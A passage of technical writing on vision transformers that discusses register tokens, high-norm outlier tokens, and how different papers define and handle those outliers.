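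Treating global information in a patch's vector as noise assumes that the vector should describe that patch. This is reasonable for a readout that locates objects, but the global information is signal for a readout that classifies the whole image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) therefore includes readouts that combine the registers with the average over patches.

Training with registers also produces a new network, whose clean maps do not explain the old one. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the outliers and editing their activations while the network runs. This keeps the weights but still changes the computation, so understanding how the original network produced its output may require examining the outliers rather than removing them.

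Which tokens count as outliers also depends on the definition. The summary in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* uses a fixed norm cutoff of 150, which makes sense only for networks with activations of a similar scale. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* instead takes the top 2% of norms in each network. This works at any scale, but it finds outliers in every network, even one without artefacts. In an image with 196 patches, about four tokens would count as outliers on average. Showing whether they are artefacts requires further evidence, such as how far their norms are from the rest and how much information they still carry about their own patch.
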